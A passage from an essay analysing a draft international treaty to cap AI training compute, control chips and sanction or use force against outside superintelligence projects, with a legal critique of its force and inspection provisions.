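Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would make these duties much more precise. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would be 100 times the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small group outside the system could not quickly train a banned model.

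The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes superintelligence anywhere as a threat to "the national security of every state on Earth". If governments signed a treaty based on that view, they could hardly deny that a foreign training run affected another member's vital interests.

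Each member would prohibit dangerous training within its own jurisdiction. The draft does not ask members to apply their criminal law to foreigners in countries that stay outside, and it does not mention the protective principle. Instead it uses other kinds of pressure on those countries:

- **Chips.** Only members could own or operate the AI chips that might be used to build a superintelligence. Members would control exports to everyone else.
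- **Surveillance.** Members would be encouraged, though not obliged, to look for dangerous AI work in outside countries. They would offer asylum to whistleblowers.
- **Sanctions and force.** Members could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities.
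- **Withdrawal.** A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. It could still face force afterwards.

Members could lawfully do much of this without any new power over outsiders. A country may generally refuse to sell chips or issue visas, subject to its trade agreements and other treaties. Denying chips would also work better than a warrant, because it could prevent a training run from starting.

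The provision on force is much harder to defend. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, on the grounds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues mention the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. These cases show that states sometimes use force against dangerous technology, but not that other states accept it as lawful.

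As safeguards, the draft would require an attacking state to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the danger had passed, and the Executive Council would review its actions. But the draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A university in an outside country could exceed 10²⁴ operations while training a model much weaker than those already on sale, and members would treat that training as a superintelligence project.

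Scher and colleagues say governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would later notify each other of major training runs. In a footnote, they suggest that members might one day treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An international court could then try individuals without any state having to show that it was the particular target. This would answer the objection about global dangers more directly than the protective principle can.

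A country of 50 million people would gain from joining, but it would have little control. Only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and each council member would have a veto. The claiming state could request an inspection of a suspicious data centre, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. If the host state were the United States or China, it could block the inspection, and the claiming state would have to rely on what the other power's inspectors and intelligence services had found.
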